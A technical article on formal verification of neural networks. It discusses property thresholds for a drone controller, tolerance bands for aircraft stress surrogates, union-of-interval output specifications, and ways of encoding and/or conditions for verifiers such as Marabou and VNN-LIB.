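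The controller receives six numbers: two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, the horizontal position and the height. It has hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU units and outputs the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Values above the midpoint, 0.187, pitch the drone down, and values below it pitch it up. For training data, the team simulated nine flights under a conventional controller and recorded 24 commands from each.

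Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state the drone eventually comes within a distance y* of the line and stays there. No available tool could handle both the unlimited time and the complicated aerodynamics, so they used the verifier Marabou and the specification language Vehicle to check single commands without simulating the flight. In the table, h is the drone's height above the line, negative when the drone is below it.

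| Property | Applies when | Required output | Raising y* makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h ≥ y* | at least 0.187 | weaker |
| 2 | h ≤ −y* | at most 0.187 | weaker |
| 3 | −y* ≤ h ≤ y*, pitch angle between −0.786 and −0.747 | 0.184 to 0.19 | stronger |
| 4 | 0 ≤ h ≤ y*, pitching down quickly and moving fast | at most 0.187 | stronger |

The output conditions are ordinary bounds, and y* appears only in the input condition. In properties 1 and 2, y* is the distance at which the requirement starts to apply. A controller that corrects its course from a distance of 2 onwards is better than one that does so only from 40, so a small critical value is good. In property 3, y* is the distance at which the requirement stops applying, so a large critical value is good because it covers more states.

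The team compared four ways of training:

- The naive network simply learned to copy the recorded commands.
- For the adversarial network, an algorithm looked near each training point for the input that changed the output most steeply, and training penalised that steepness.
- The DL2 and Gödel networks, named after two methods of turning a logical formula into a training penalty, were trained on the properties themselves (all but property 3), with y* set to 2.

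| Property | Naive | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | fails | fails | – | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the reported thresholds are whole numbers. Kessler and colleagues do not describe how they searched for them or how they counted timeouts. Each network has only 11 ReLU units, and therefore at most 2,048 combinations of active and inactive units, so verifier weakness is a less likely explanation here than for a large network.

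The critical value for property 1 is the greatest height above the line at which the network fails to pitch the drone down. Better training reduced it from 46 to between 27 and 30. Penalising steepness in general worked as well as DL2, which targeted the property directly. But even 27 is far above the value of 2 used in training, and the team describes the guaranteed region as "so wide as to be useless in real applications".

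The values for property 2 may be even less informative. The training data covers horizontal positions from 0.48 to 41.7, so a drone near the line has heights down to roughly −42. Within those ranges, no state can be much more than 41 or 42 below the line. At y* = 42, property 2 may therefore apply to no states and so hold for any network, which would explain why all four networks have the same value. The naive network's 46 for property 1 could have a similar explanation. If the greatest height in the data was about 4.3, as in the team's later flight test, no state is more than 46 above the line.

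The large values also involve states that a real flight is unlikely to reach. The verifier checks every combination of values within the training ranges, including those for a drone that has travelled forward 40 units without descending. The recorded flights followed the line, so the network was probably trained on few examples like this. A failure there shows that the network extrapolates badly, but not that the drone would leave its path in normal flight.

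Property 3 is more informative about behaviour near the line, where a real drone would spend most of its time. It failed at every y* the team tried, so the command is sometimes outside the middle half of its range even when the drone is close to the line and pitched at about the line's angle.

Property 4 succeeded at every y*. The paper groups it with properties 1 and 2, where lower is better, but its formula gets stronger as y* grows, so the 0 in the table understates the result. The success may still be vacuous. The paper describes the behaviour as absent from the training data, and if the required speeds are outside the training ranges, property 4 also applies to no states.

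For a fifth property, the team moved each training input by up to ε and limited the change in output to L*/ε, which gives every training point its own interval. Raising ε strengthens the property because it enlarges the input region and narrows the interval. The team tested 16 combinations of ε and L*. In ten of them, the permitted change is 1 or more, far beyond the range of real commands, and both networks passed at every point. Under the stricter combinations, the adversarial network did better. For example, when ε was 0.001 and the permitted change was 0.01, it passed at 23.9% of points, compared with 17.0% for the other network.

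Two results look inconsistent. With a permitted change of 0.1, the naive network passed at 96.1% of points for ε = 0.0001 and at 98.5% for ε = 0.001. The larger ε is the stricter requirement, so its pass rate can't be higher on the same points. Timeouts may have excluded different points in each case.

The team also simulated the flight with CORA, a tool that over-approximates all the states a controlled system can reach over time. The drone started at a height between 1.43 and 4.29, with its other five values fixed, and had to be within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. The adversarial network passed and the naive one failed, but because CORA over-approximates, the failure doesn't prove that any real flight would miss.

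The same adversarial network succeeds with a distance of 2 in one test and needs 30 in the other. These results are compatible because the flight test covers only the states that can follow from a narrow range of starting heights, while property 1 covers the whole range of the training data. Kessler and colleagues add that the adversarial network may have done better partly because it copied the original controller more accurately.

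### Tolerance bands for aircraft stress predictions

Airbus uses a different kind of band for networks that predict stress in aircraft parts. These surrogate models replace slow physical simulations, and maintenance planners could use them to assess each aircraft individually. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, verified research prototypes that take 216 loads and predict 81 stresses. When each load changes by up to 5%, each predicted stress fᵢ must stay within a tolerance of its original value:

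- within 1, if the original prediction is between −10 and 10
- within 5% of the original prediction otherwise.

The permitted range is narrowest when the original prediction is near zero and widens as the prediction moves away from zero in either direction. The fixed tolerance is needed near zero because 5% of a very small stress would allow almost no change.

The team tested 1,000 sets of loads, counting a set as a violation if any of its 81 outputs left its band. The property held for 558 sets and was violated for 442 when the network was trained for only 2 passes through the data. After 500 passes, it held for 552 and was violated for 448, so longer training did not make the predictions more stable. Some outputs failed far more often than others. Most violations involved predictions with an absolute value above 10, and the team suggests investigating looser limits.

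The shape of the tolerance band may explain part of this. A prediction of 10 is allowed to change by up to 1, but a prediction of 10.1 by only 0.505. The tolerance doesn't reach 1 again until the prediction is 20, so the rule is strictest, in absolute terms, for predictions just above 10.

Using 5% for both loads and stresses can also be too strict for an accurate model. Suppose one load adds 60 to a stress and another subtracts 40, leaving 20. The 5% band then allows a change of 1. If the first load grows by 5% and the second shrinks by 5%, the true stress rises to 63 − 38 = 25, a change of 5, so a surrogate that predicted it correctly would fail. Some of the 442 violations could therefore come from loads that partly cancel rather than from real errors, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

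Kessler and colleagues varied a threshold and obtained one number per network and property, determined by the worst state. Ducoffe and colleagues kept the tolerance fixed and counted failures, which shows how common they are but not how large. Bisecting on the tolerance at each test point would show both, by finding the smallest percentage that holds there. Checking all 1,000 points took 16.6 seconds for the lightly trained network, so ten rounds would take about three minutes at that rate, though checks near each critical value could be slower. Bisecting separately for each output would show which of the 81 stresses need a wider band and which need a better model.

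## Outputs allowed in a union of intervals

Some tasks have two good answers with bad ones between them. When an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, a car can steer left or right but must not go straight. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) simulates this task and a similar one in which another vehicle approaches from the side, and the car can either speed up and pass first or slow down and let it through.

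Angles can also produce a union of intervals, because they wrap around. Suppose a network outputs a direction as a number from −180 to 180 degrees. If the true direction is 180, the outputs 179 and −179 are both wrong by one degree. A tolerance of 2 degrees therefore allows outputs from 178 to 180 and from −180 to −178.

A union specification covers such cases. Its allowed set is several intervals joined by "or", and the forbidden outputs between two neighbouring intervals are the gap. For a steering command y between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), it could be:

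−1 ≤ y ≤ −0.3 or 0.3 ≤ y ≤ 1.

If a network fails a specification that allows outputs in one interval, the specification can be relaxed to allow a union of two, which is a weaker requirement than either interval alone. For a network with one output, this relaxation changes the verdict much less often than one might expect.

### Two meanings of "left or right"

The specification requires the output for every input to be in interval A or interval B, and the interval may differ between inputs. A stronger specification would require the outputs for all inputs to be in A, or the outputs for all inputs to be in B.

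A lookup table that steers left from the left half of the road and right from the right half satisfies the weaker statement and violates the stronger one. For most neural networks with one output, however, the two statements always have the same verdict. This follows from three conditions:

- The network is continuous, which means that its output never jumps as the input changes gradually. Every ReLU network is continuous.
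- The input region is connected, so a path inside the region joins any two inputs. A box that gives each input variable a range is connected.
- The allowed intervals include their end points and do not touch, so there is a gap between them.

Suppose input a gives an output in the lower interval and input b gives one in the upper interval. The output changes continuously along a path from a to b inside the region, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value in the gap between the intervals. Each input that produces such a value is a counterexample.

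So if the union requirement holds, a single interval contains all the outputs. Conversely, if one interval contains all the outputs, the union requirement holds. The same reasoning works for three or more intervals.

This proof relies on the general fact that a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) use this fact in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* to compare ways of writing rotations as numbers, and they note that the units of a network are typically continuous. The conclusion about union specifications follows from the same fact by the short step above.

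It also means that if A is violated and "A or B" holds, every output of the network over the region is in B.

### Evaluating one input first

The proof leads to a simple procedure for a continuous network, a connected region and disjoint intervals:

1. Run the network on any one input in the region.
2. If the output is in none of the allowed intervals, that input is a counterexample and the union is violated.
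3. Otherwise, verify only the interval that contains the output. The verdict for this interval is also the verdict for the union.

Reducing the union to one interval means the verifier no longer has to handle an "or". A union of intervals combines "and" with "or", and Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* that most leading verifiers are optimised for simpler output conditions. The reduction also makes it possible to use methods that exclude unions. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, require the allowed set to be one connected piece without holes. They describe this requirement as not strict because many common sets meet it. The proof supports them for a single output and a connected region, because one evaluation reduces the union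 to an interval.

If step 3 returns "violated", the verifier's counterexample has an output outside the chosen interval, but that output may be in another allowed interval. In that case, the input is not a counterexample to the union, but one must exist on the line segment between it and the first input, and bisection can find it. Bisection runs the network on the midpoint of the two inputs. If the output is in the gap, the search ends. Otherwise, the midpoint replaces the input whose output is on the same side of the gap.

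Suppose the allowed outputs of the small network N from the earlier sections are [−0.5, 0] and [0.5, 1]. The input 0 gives −0.5, in the lower interval, and the input 1 gives 1, in the upper one. Bisection then finds a counterexample in three more evaluations. The input 0.5 gives 0, in the lower interval, 0.75 gives 0.5, in the upper one, and 0.625 gives 0.25, in the gap between them.

The search stays fast when the gap is narrow. With a gap from 0.29 to 0.31, the seventh midpoint, 0.6484375, gives an output of 0.296875, inside the gap, whereas random testing would need 100 inputs on average. It is worth running the network on a few inputs before starting a verifier, because any two outputs in different intervals already prove that some input gives an output outside the union.

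### Narrowing the gap

N rises from −0.5 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 0.5, then twice as steeply to 1 at x = 1. The table shows the verdict on [0, 1] as the allowed set grows.

| Allowed outputs | Inputs that violate it | Share of region | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0] | above 0.5 | 50% | violated |
| [−0.5, 0] or [0.5, 1] | between 0.5 and 0.75 | 25% | violated |
| [−0.5, 0.2] or [0.4, 1] | between 0.6 and 0.7 | 10% | violated |
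| [−0.5, 0.29] or [0.31, 1] | between 0.645 and 0.655 | 1% | violated |
| [−0.5, 1] | none | 0% | holds |

If a network has outputs on both sides of a gap between allowed intervals, narrowing the gap shrinks the violating set but doesn't change the verdict until the gap closes. Bisecting on the gap's width will therefore only approach zero. With a threshold such as y ≤ c, by contrast, a large enough relaxation makes the specification hold without dropping the requirement.

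On the smaller region [0, 0.65], N reaches at most 0.3. A specification with a gap from 0.2 to 0.4 is violated because the outputs end inside the gap, but one with a gap from 0.35 to 0.4 holds because all the outputs are in the lower interval.

The smallest margin is no more informative than the verdict. A network that crosses the gap always produces the value in the middle, which misses the nearest allowed value by half the gap's width. No other output in the gap misses by more, so the smallest margin is minus half the gap's width for every network that crosses the gap and stays within the outer limits. For the gap from 0 to 0.5, it is −0.25 whether the network crosses gradually or almost instantly.

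The size of the violating set distinguishes networks, but a smaller set does not always mean a better network. N rises by 2 per unit of input in this part of the region, so the violating share is half the gap's width. A network that rose by 20 per unit would violate the same specification on a tenth as many inputs, but it would be more sensitive to small changes in the input. A very small violating set may therefore result from an abrupt switch between two answers.

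### Input regions in separate pieces

Removing the inputs between 0.5 and 0.75 from the region leaves [0, 0.5] and [0.75, 1]. N's outputs fill [−0.5, 0] on the first piece and [0.5, 1] on the second. The outputs now satisfy the union requirement but not the requirement for either interval alone, which is possible because the two pieces are disconnected.

The one-input procedure still works if the user applies it to each piece of the input region separately. The user evaluates the network once per piece to find which interval to verify for that piece, and the union requirement holds if every piece passes. Some methods accept the pieces directly. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) allows both the input region and the allowed set to be unions of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides). It computes the exact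 set of outputs and checks whether any of it lies outside the allowed set. As before, the drawback is the number of cases, which can double with each unit in a layer. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (Chung and Kousik, 2025) also computes exact outputs for nonconvex input regions, and uses them to train networks of up to 240 units to avoid a forbidden region.

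Cutting a connected region into touching boxes, as branch and bound does, doesn't create this exception, because the inputs on a shared edge belong to both boxes. Suppose an engineer requires a left command for x ≤ 0.5 and a right command for x ≥ 0.5. No output satisfies both requirements at x = 0.5, and the output of a network that satisfied them everywhere else would have to jump there. For a continuous network to satisfy the specification, there must be a strip between the two parts where intermediate commands are allowed.

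Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, face the same limits in building networks that satisfy several input-output rules by design. Their network averages the outputs of several predictors, weighted by how close the input is to each rule's region. They guarantee a continuous output only if no two of these regions meet just at their edges. Each rule's allowed set must also be convex, so that an average of allowed outputs is itself allowed. A union of separate intervals is not convex. For example, averaging a left command of −0.5 and a right command of 0.5 gives straight ahead, which is in neither interval.

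An input region can also be disconnected because of how an angle is encoded. Suppose a network receives the bearing of another aircraft as a number from −π to π, with 0 straight ahead, and a specification covers every aircraft within π/4 of directly behind. The input region then consists of two intervals, one ending at π and the other starting at −π. The directions form one connected arc, but the network receives them as two separate ranges of numbers and may treat nearly identical directions differently if they fall on either side of directly behind. A union specification could hold over this region despite the inconsistency.

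### Networks that jump

Activations such as sign and floor jump from one value to another, so a network that uses them can produce outputs in both intervals without producing any in the gap between them. An example is y = 0.25 + 0.5 · sign(x − 0.6), where sign gives −1 for negative numbers and 1 for the rest. On [0, 1], the outputs are −0.25 and 0.75, so "[−0.5, 0] or [0.5, 1]" holds but neither interval alone does. Under the common convention that sign(0) = 0, the input 0.6 gives 0.25. This input alone violates the union, and random tests would almost never find it. Sigmoid and tanh are continuous, so the original argument applies to them.

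Some designers deliberately add a jump to force outputs into a union. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, propose a final layer that leaves an allowed output unchanged and moves any other to the nearest allowed value. Pal and Li (2026), in *DisjunctiveNet*, instead find an allowed output by solving a small optimisation problem. In their example, allowed outputs lie in [0, 3] or [7, 10], and the layer sends a raw output of 4.5 to 3.

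The output of such a layer must jump in the middle of the gap. Raw outputs just below 5 are mapped to 3, and just above 5 to 7. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer as differentiable, but with two separate intervals it can't be differentiable at that midpoint. Pal and Li acknowledge that their solution may change discontinuously, and they compute training gradients from a smoothed version of the problem.

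With a nearest-value layer added, N maps inputs between 0.5 and 0.625 to 0, and inputs between 0.625 and 0.75 to 0.5. The layer guarantees that the output is in the union for any weights, but not that it is the right value for a particular input. Near 0.625, a tiny change in the input can now change the output by 0.5.

Rounding in computer arithmetic makes every network's outputs change in very small jumps. In single precision, neighbouring inputs near 0.65 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so N's computed outputs near 0.3 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. A gap of 10⁻⁸ in the allowed outputs could fall between two of them, and the program that runs the network would then satisfy a specification that the mathematical network violates. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this difference by verifying the code itself. When a gap is much wider than the rounding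 steps, the computed outputs can't jump across it, so the argument remains reliable in practice.

### Several outputs with touching regions

Classifiers and many controllers have one output per possible answer and select the answer with the highest output. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), a robot chooses between forward, left and right. Under one property, the robot must never select forward when an obstacle on its front left is closer than 185 mm, so both left and right are acceptable.

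Here a network can switch between acceptable answers without passing through a bad one. Suppose x runs from 0 to 1 and the scores are:

- forward: 0
- left: 1 − x
- right: x

Left has the highest score when x is below 0.5, and right has the highest score when x is above 0.5. At x = 0.5, left and right both score 0.5 and forward scores 0. The requirement "left or right" therefore holds for every input, but "always left" and "always right" are both false.

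The scores are continuous, but the region where left wins and the region where right wins touch where the two scores tie. The exception depends on this contact, and having several outputs is not enough to create it. If a gap separated the two allowed regions, a connected set of outputs still couldn't lie partly in each without also entering the gap.

Running the network on one input is therefore not enough to choose which alternative to verify for a specification such as "class A or class B". The same applies to the collision-avoidance property from Katz and colleagues that allows either of two advisories. A verifier may have to split the input region and prove a different alternative in each part.

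### Joining the two ends of an angle

For a direction near 180 degrees, the gap between the allowed intervals comes from representing the angle as a single number. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, compares methods of predicting how far a photograph has been rotated and notes that a single-number output is inherently discontinuous for angles. If the correct direction moves gradually past 180 degrees, from 179 to −179, the correct number jumps by 358. A continuous network can't make that jump, so for some input in between it outputs 0, the opposite direction.

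The remedy is to output two numbers, c for the cosine of the angle and s for the sine. The directions 179 and −179 then become (−0.9998, 0.0175) and (−0.9998, −0.0175), which are close together. The requirement to be within 2 degrees of 180 becomes:

s ≤ −0.0349c and s ≥ 0.0349c and c ≤ −0.5,

where 0.0349 is the tangent of 2 degrees. The first two conditions describe a narrow wedge around the direction 180. The third excludes the point (0, 0), which has no direction. The value −0.5 is a choice, and any negative number would exclude that point. The two intervals have become one connected set, described by linear inequalities joined only by "and". A network can now go from 179 to −179 through s = 0, which is 180 degrees.

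The wedge doesn't require c and s to form an exact cosine and sine, which matters because trained networks may not produce such pairs. Woehrer's version, for example, only penalises outputs whose length differs from 1. The specification should apply to c and s directly, because converting them back to one angle reintroduces the jump at 180 degrees.

How much the recoding improves predictions depends on the task. For rotations in three dimensions, Zhou and colleagues found mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher with discontinuous encodings in one test, and some errors exceeded 170 degrees even after training. But *IP-GNO* (2026), a network that estimates voltages in electricity grids, had an average angle error of 0.0748° with sine and cosine and 0.0711° with a direct angle. This difference is within the variation between training runs, and the designers kept the recoding as a safeguard. Even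 when accuracy stays the same, the recoding helps verification because it makes the allowed set simpler.

This kind of recoding cannot solve the obstacle problem. It is correct to join −180° and 180° because they are the same direction, but left and right are different manoeuvres, and the command halfway between them leads into the obstacle.

### What counterexamples in the gap reveal

A counterexample in the gap occurs where the network switches from one acceptable answer to the other. With one input variable, as in N, the violating inputs around a switch form a short interval. With more variables, they form a band that separates the inputs with one answer from those with the other.

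Failures beyond the outer limits differ from those at the switch because the outputs are too extreme. If the allowed set for N were [−0.4, 0] or [0.5, 0.9], inputs below 0.1 and above 0.95 would also fail in this way. Sorting counterexamples by output separates the two kinds of failure.

In road experiments by Zou and colleagues, the continuous controllers steered left from the left side of the road, right from the right side, and almost straight near the centre. The team tested starting positions at the centre and one centimetre to either side. The starts that led to violations covered less than a centimetre. Random tests easily miss such a narrow strip, and the controller had seemed safe when the team evaluated it from random starts. On a real robot moving at 0.3 metres per second, the continuous controller avoided the obstacle when starting from the sides but hit it when starting from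 the centre.

A single command in the gap does not necessarily lead to a collision, since a car that starts straight could still turn later. Zou and colleagues therefore analyzed whole journeys and proved that no continuous controller can safely reach the goal from every possible starting state if those states surround the obstacle and the goal region does not. In less extreme cases, a continuous controller can be safe by always passing on the same side, even when the other side would be shorter. This matches the result for single outputs, where a network satisfies the union only if all its outputs stay within one of the intervals.

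Their solution is a network that outputs several actions with weights and selects the one with the highest weight, which lets the command jump. It avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried on the robot. If a network must be continuous, an engineer can require the same side throughout, or move the switch between sides to inputs that can't occur in use and exclude those inputs from the region.

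Either choice requires knowing where the switch is, and a counterexample shows only one point of it. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) argues that a yes-or-no verdict can hide information about safety, and proposes computing all the safe or unsafe parts of the input region instead. This is especially useful for unions, because the verdict is the same whether a switch covers a quarter of the region or a millionth of it.

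*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists counterexample regions for a published union specification. The network sets the acceleration of a car that follows another car. It may always choose full braking. It may also choose zero acceleration if one safety condition holds, or another value within the car's limits if a different condition holds. These options come from a control strategy already proven safe for an unlimited time. Depending on the network's size and the approximation used, the verification tool either proved that the network satisfied the specification or listed all regions of counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds.

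The allowed set in this example depends on the distance and speed of the cars. A continuous network must give the same output throughout any connected set of states where only full braking and zero acceleration are allowed, because it cannot jump between the two values.

Teuber and colleagues did not compare their specification with one that allowed only a single interval, and no published study appears to report results for both on the same network. A single comparison on a large region would reveal little, because the union can pass where the single interval fails only if every output is in the added interval. Comparing them on many small regions would be more useful.

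For example, we can cut [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and verify N on each. The specification [−0.5, 0] holds on the five pieces up to 0.5. If we also allow outputs in [0.5, 1], the specification holds on the two pieces from 0.8 to 1 as well, where N consistently gives the second answer. It still fails on the three pieces between 0.5 and 0.8, which contain the switch between answers.

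## Writing "and" and "or" in a form verifiers accept

A verifier searches for counterexamples, so it needs the output condition in negated form. Negation swaps "and" and "or", so a simple requirement can become a complicated query.

### What the verifier looks for

The requirement that y lie in [a, b] means y ≥ a and y ≤ b. An output violates it if either inequality fails, so the verifier searches for an output with y < a or y > b.

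Suppose the requirement also allows a second interval [c, d] above the first. An output now breaks the requirement only if it lies outside both intervals:

(y < a or y > b) and (y < c or y > d).

To get a plain list of alternatives, we multiply this out by taking one condition from each bracket.

| From the first bracket | From the second | Together |
|---|---|---|
| y < a | y < c | y < a |
| y < a | y > d | impossible |
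| y > b | y < c | b < y < c |
| y > b | y > d | y > d |

Three cases remain: the output is below both intervals, between them, or above both. The middle case is a conjunction because the output must be above b and below c. For the small network N with allowed outputs [−0.5, 0] or [0.5, 1], the verifier looks for y < −0.5, or 0 < y < 0.5, or y > 1.

With k intervals there are k brackets and 2ᵏ combinations, but only k + 1 are possible. The intervals lie in order along a line, so a forbidden output is above the first few and below the rest. Ten intervals therefore give 11 cases instead of 1,024. Conditions on several outputs have no such order, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

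A requirement that begins "for every" also becomes an "or" in the query. The learned index from the earlier section has an output interval for every range of keys. A counterexample needs only one range in which the output is too low or too high, so the query has two alternatives per range. If a classifier with ten labels must keep its label, the query has nine alternatives, one for each label that could score higher than the correct one.

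### At least one box detects the object

The YOLO benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, has a natural "or" in its requirement. Its network is a reduced version of YOLOv2, a program that finds objects in pictures. The network divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in total, each with a position, a confidence score and a classification. The requirement is that, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still detects the object with confidence above a threshold.

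Different boxes may detect the object in different versions of the image. Two boxes can detect it at once, so the network can switch from one to the other without failing in between. This is impossible with separate intervals on a single output. Requiring one particular box to detect the object in every version would be a stronger specification.

In a counterexample, every box fails. If a box failed only through low confidence, the query would be one long conjunction, which is easy to write. But a box can also fail by naming the wrong class, so the query needs "low confidence or wrong class" for each of the 845 boxes, joined by "and". Expanding this into a list of alternatives would give 2⁸⁴⁵ of them, or about 10²⁵⁴. Counting only the boxes near the object would shorten the list, but it would also strengthen the requirement, because fewer boxes could satisfy it.

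### What the file format allows

According to Kaulen and colleagues, specifications in the 2025 competition were disjunctions of conjunctions for both inputs and outputs. A union of intervals fits this form once multiplied out.

Other descriptions of VNN-LIB 1.0 differ. Afzal and colleagues write that it supports any combination of "and" and "or" over linear conditions, while *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) says it allows only conjunctions. They probably disagree because version 1.0 never had a formal syntax. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that different tools implemented incompatible variants of it. A tool may also handle a legal formula badly, because most leading verifiers are optimised for simpler conditions, typically those that use only "and" or only "or".

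Version 2.0 has a precise grammar. After a line that gives the version, the query for N and its two allowed intervals looks like this:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] -0.5)
            (and (> Y[0] 0.0) (< Y[0] 0.5))
            (> Y[0] 1.0)))
```

The operator comes before the things it joins, and "and" and "or" can be nested to any depth. The grammar has no "not", so the user still has to work out the negation. Leaving out "not" doesn't limit what the format can express, because every comparison has an opposite, such as > for ≤.

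Roy and colleagues also define a query as satisfiable if some input makes all the assertions true at once. This definition does not refer to requirements or counterexamples, so a user who forgets to negate the requirement will get a correct answer to the wrong question. Suppose the requirement for N is y ≤ 1, and the user writes `(<= Y[0] 1.0)` instead of `(> Y[0] 1.0)`. The verifier finds x = 0 and returns "satisfiable", which the user reads as "violated", although the requirement holds. Running the network on that input exposes the mistake, since the output of −0.5 meets the requirement.

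The word `real` in the query lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers. By using it, the user accepts that rounding may make the verdict wrong for the program that runs in practice. Types such as `float32` refer instead to the computer's arithmetic.

Version 2.0 can also refer to hidden units, to several networks, or to two runs of the same network, as monotonicity requires. With version 1.0, users had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Verifiers could not share bounds between the copies, and they checked the merged file rather than the one in use.

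Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its syntax and meaning are consistent. This could later help prove that a program that rewrites queries, for instance by multiplying out brackets, preserves their meaning. Verifiers don't have to support every feature of the new version, so users may still need to rewrite a formula for a particular tool.

CAISAR, the platform that Alberti and colleagues built, does much of this rewriting automatically. The user writes the requirement in a language that includes "not" and "for all". CAISAR translates it into queries for nine verification tools and, where necessary, moves part of the formula into the network.

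### One query per case

The simplest way to handle an "or" in a query is to run the verifier once for each alternative. For N and its two allowed intervals, this takes three runs:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| y < −0.5 | no such input |
| 0 < y < 0.5 | found, for example x = 0.625 |
| y > 1 | no such input |

The overall verdict is "violated" if any run finds a counterexample, and "holds" only if every run proves that none exists. If no run finds a counterexample and at least one run is undecided, the verdict is "undecided".

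This method works with almost any verifier and shows whether the outputs fail below, above or in the gap, but each run recomputes many of the same bounds. The method is also impractical for a formula like the one for YOLO, which has an enormous number of alternatives.

Splitting the requirement instead of the query can give the wrong verdict, because a network with several outputs can satisfy "A or B" while violating both "always A" and "always B", as the previous section showed.

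### Giving the solver the "or" directly

Some solvers accept "or" conditions as part of the query. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists disjunctions of conjunctions among the constraints that Marabou supports, along with ReLU, maximum and absolute value.

These constraints are similar because a ReLU is itself an "or". For input z and output r, either z ≥ 0 and r = z, or z ≤ 0 and r = 0. A maximum also contains an "or", because m = max(a, b) means that m ≥ a, m ≥ b, and either m ≤ a or m ≤ b. Marabou already splits such constraints into cases during its search, and it can split the alternatives in a specification the same way within the same search, so bounds computed before a split remain useful in every case. For queries with these constraints, Marabou can also produce a proof of "holds" that another program can check.

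The drawback, as Afzal and colleagues note, is that the user is then limited to that solver. Marabou runs on ordinary processors and does less well on large networks. In the 2023 competition it solved 594 problems, the second-highest total, while α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors, solved 721.

### Minimum and maximum layers

Bunel and colleagues build the formula into the network instead. As an earlier section explained, they add layers that compute the margin, and the requirement holds if the smallest margin is not negative. "And" and "or" fit into this scheme easily:

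- The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, because both conditions must hold.
- The margin of "A or B" is the larger of the two, because one is enough.

For the allowed outputs [−0.5, 0] or [0.5, 1], this gives

margin = max( min(y + 0.5, −y), min(y − 0.5, 1 − y) ).

At y = 0.25, in the middle of the gap, both minimums are −0.25, so the margin is −0.25. At y = 0.8, the first minimum is −0.8 and the second is 0.2, so the margin is 0.2 and the output is allowed.

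The encoding is exact and needs only one query, however many times "or" occurs. The user doesn't have to negate anything by hand, because a counterexample is an input with a negative margin. If a verifier supports only ReLU, the user can write max(a, b) as a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) as a − ReLU(a − b).

Bunel and colleagues stress that this encoding does not make the problem easier to solve. Consider the requirement "y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0", which every number satisfies. Its margin is max(−y, y), which equals −y + ReLU(2y). For y from −1 to 1, bounding the two terms separately gives a smallest margin of −1, so the proof fails for the same reason as in the earlier absolute-value network. The encoding has added a ReLU on which the verifier may have to split. Splitting on it solves the problem here, but this is the same as considering the two alternatives separately.

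### Sums of ReLUs

Afzal and colleagues also add layers, but theirs contain only ReLUs and sums, and they encode the negated requirement. They wanted to avoid multiplying formulas out because, besides the exponential growth, the verifier can't reuse results from one alternative for the others, and its code may still need changes. Another option is to multiply conditions together, as in (y − a)(y − b)(y − c)(y − d) ≤ 0, which describes two intervals with a single inequality. But verifiers handle such products very inefficiently.

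A plain "and" is easy to encode. If e₁ to eₙ are linear expressions and each must be at most 0, the added layer computes

S = ReLU(e₁) + … + ReLU(eₙ).

The sum S is zero if all the conditions hold and positive if any fails. It can also represent an "or", since S > 0 exactly when at least one expression is positive, and neither case needs approximation.

The difficulty comes with nested formulas. For an "and", zero means true, while for an "or", a positive number means true. The output of one therefore can't serve as the input of the other until something reverses it. Afzal and colleagues use a flip, b − v, which turns a small signal v into a large one and a large one into a small one. The flip needs a clear dividing line between small and large, so they choose a small positive number η. A true "and" must give at most η, and a true "or" must give at least η. The construction has three rules:

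1. The condition e ≤ 0 becomes the signal −e + η inside an "and", and e + η inside an "or".
2. For an "and" of k parts with signals v₁ to vₖ, add up the terms ReLU(b − vᵢ), where b = η(1 + 1/k). If every part is true, each signal is at least η, so each term is at most η/k and the sum is at most η.
3. For an "or", add up the terms ReLU(2η − vᵢ). If one part is true, its signal is at most η, so its term is at least η and so is the sum.

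The number of added units grows in proportion to the formula's length, and the number of added layers is at most the formula's depth.

To see this on N, let the allowed outputs be y ≤ 0 or 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. A counterexample satisfies

(y > 0 and y < 0.5) or y > 1.

We take η = 0.1, which is far too large for practical use but makes the effect visible. In the "and", the conditions −y < 0 and y − 0.5 < 0 become the signals y + 0.1 and 0.6 − y. With b = 0.15, the second rule gives

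G = ReLU(0.05 − y) + ReLU(y − 0.45).

The condition 1 − y < 0 becomes 1.1 − y, and the third rule combines it with G:

V = ReLU(0.2 − G) + ReLU(y − 0.9).

Since the inequalities are strict, the verifier looks for an input with V > 0.1.

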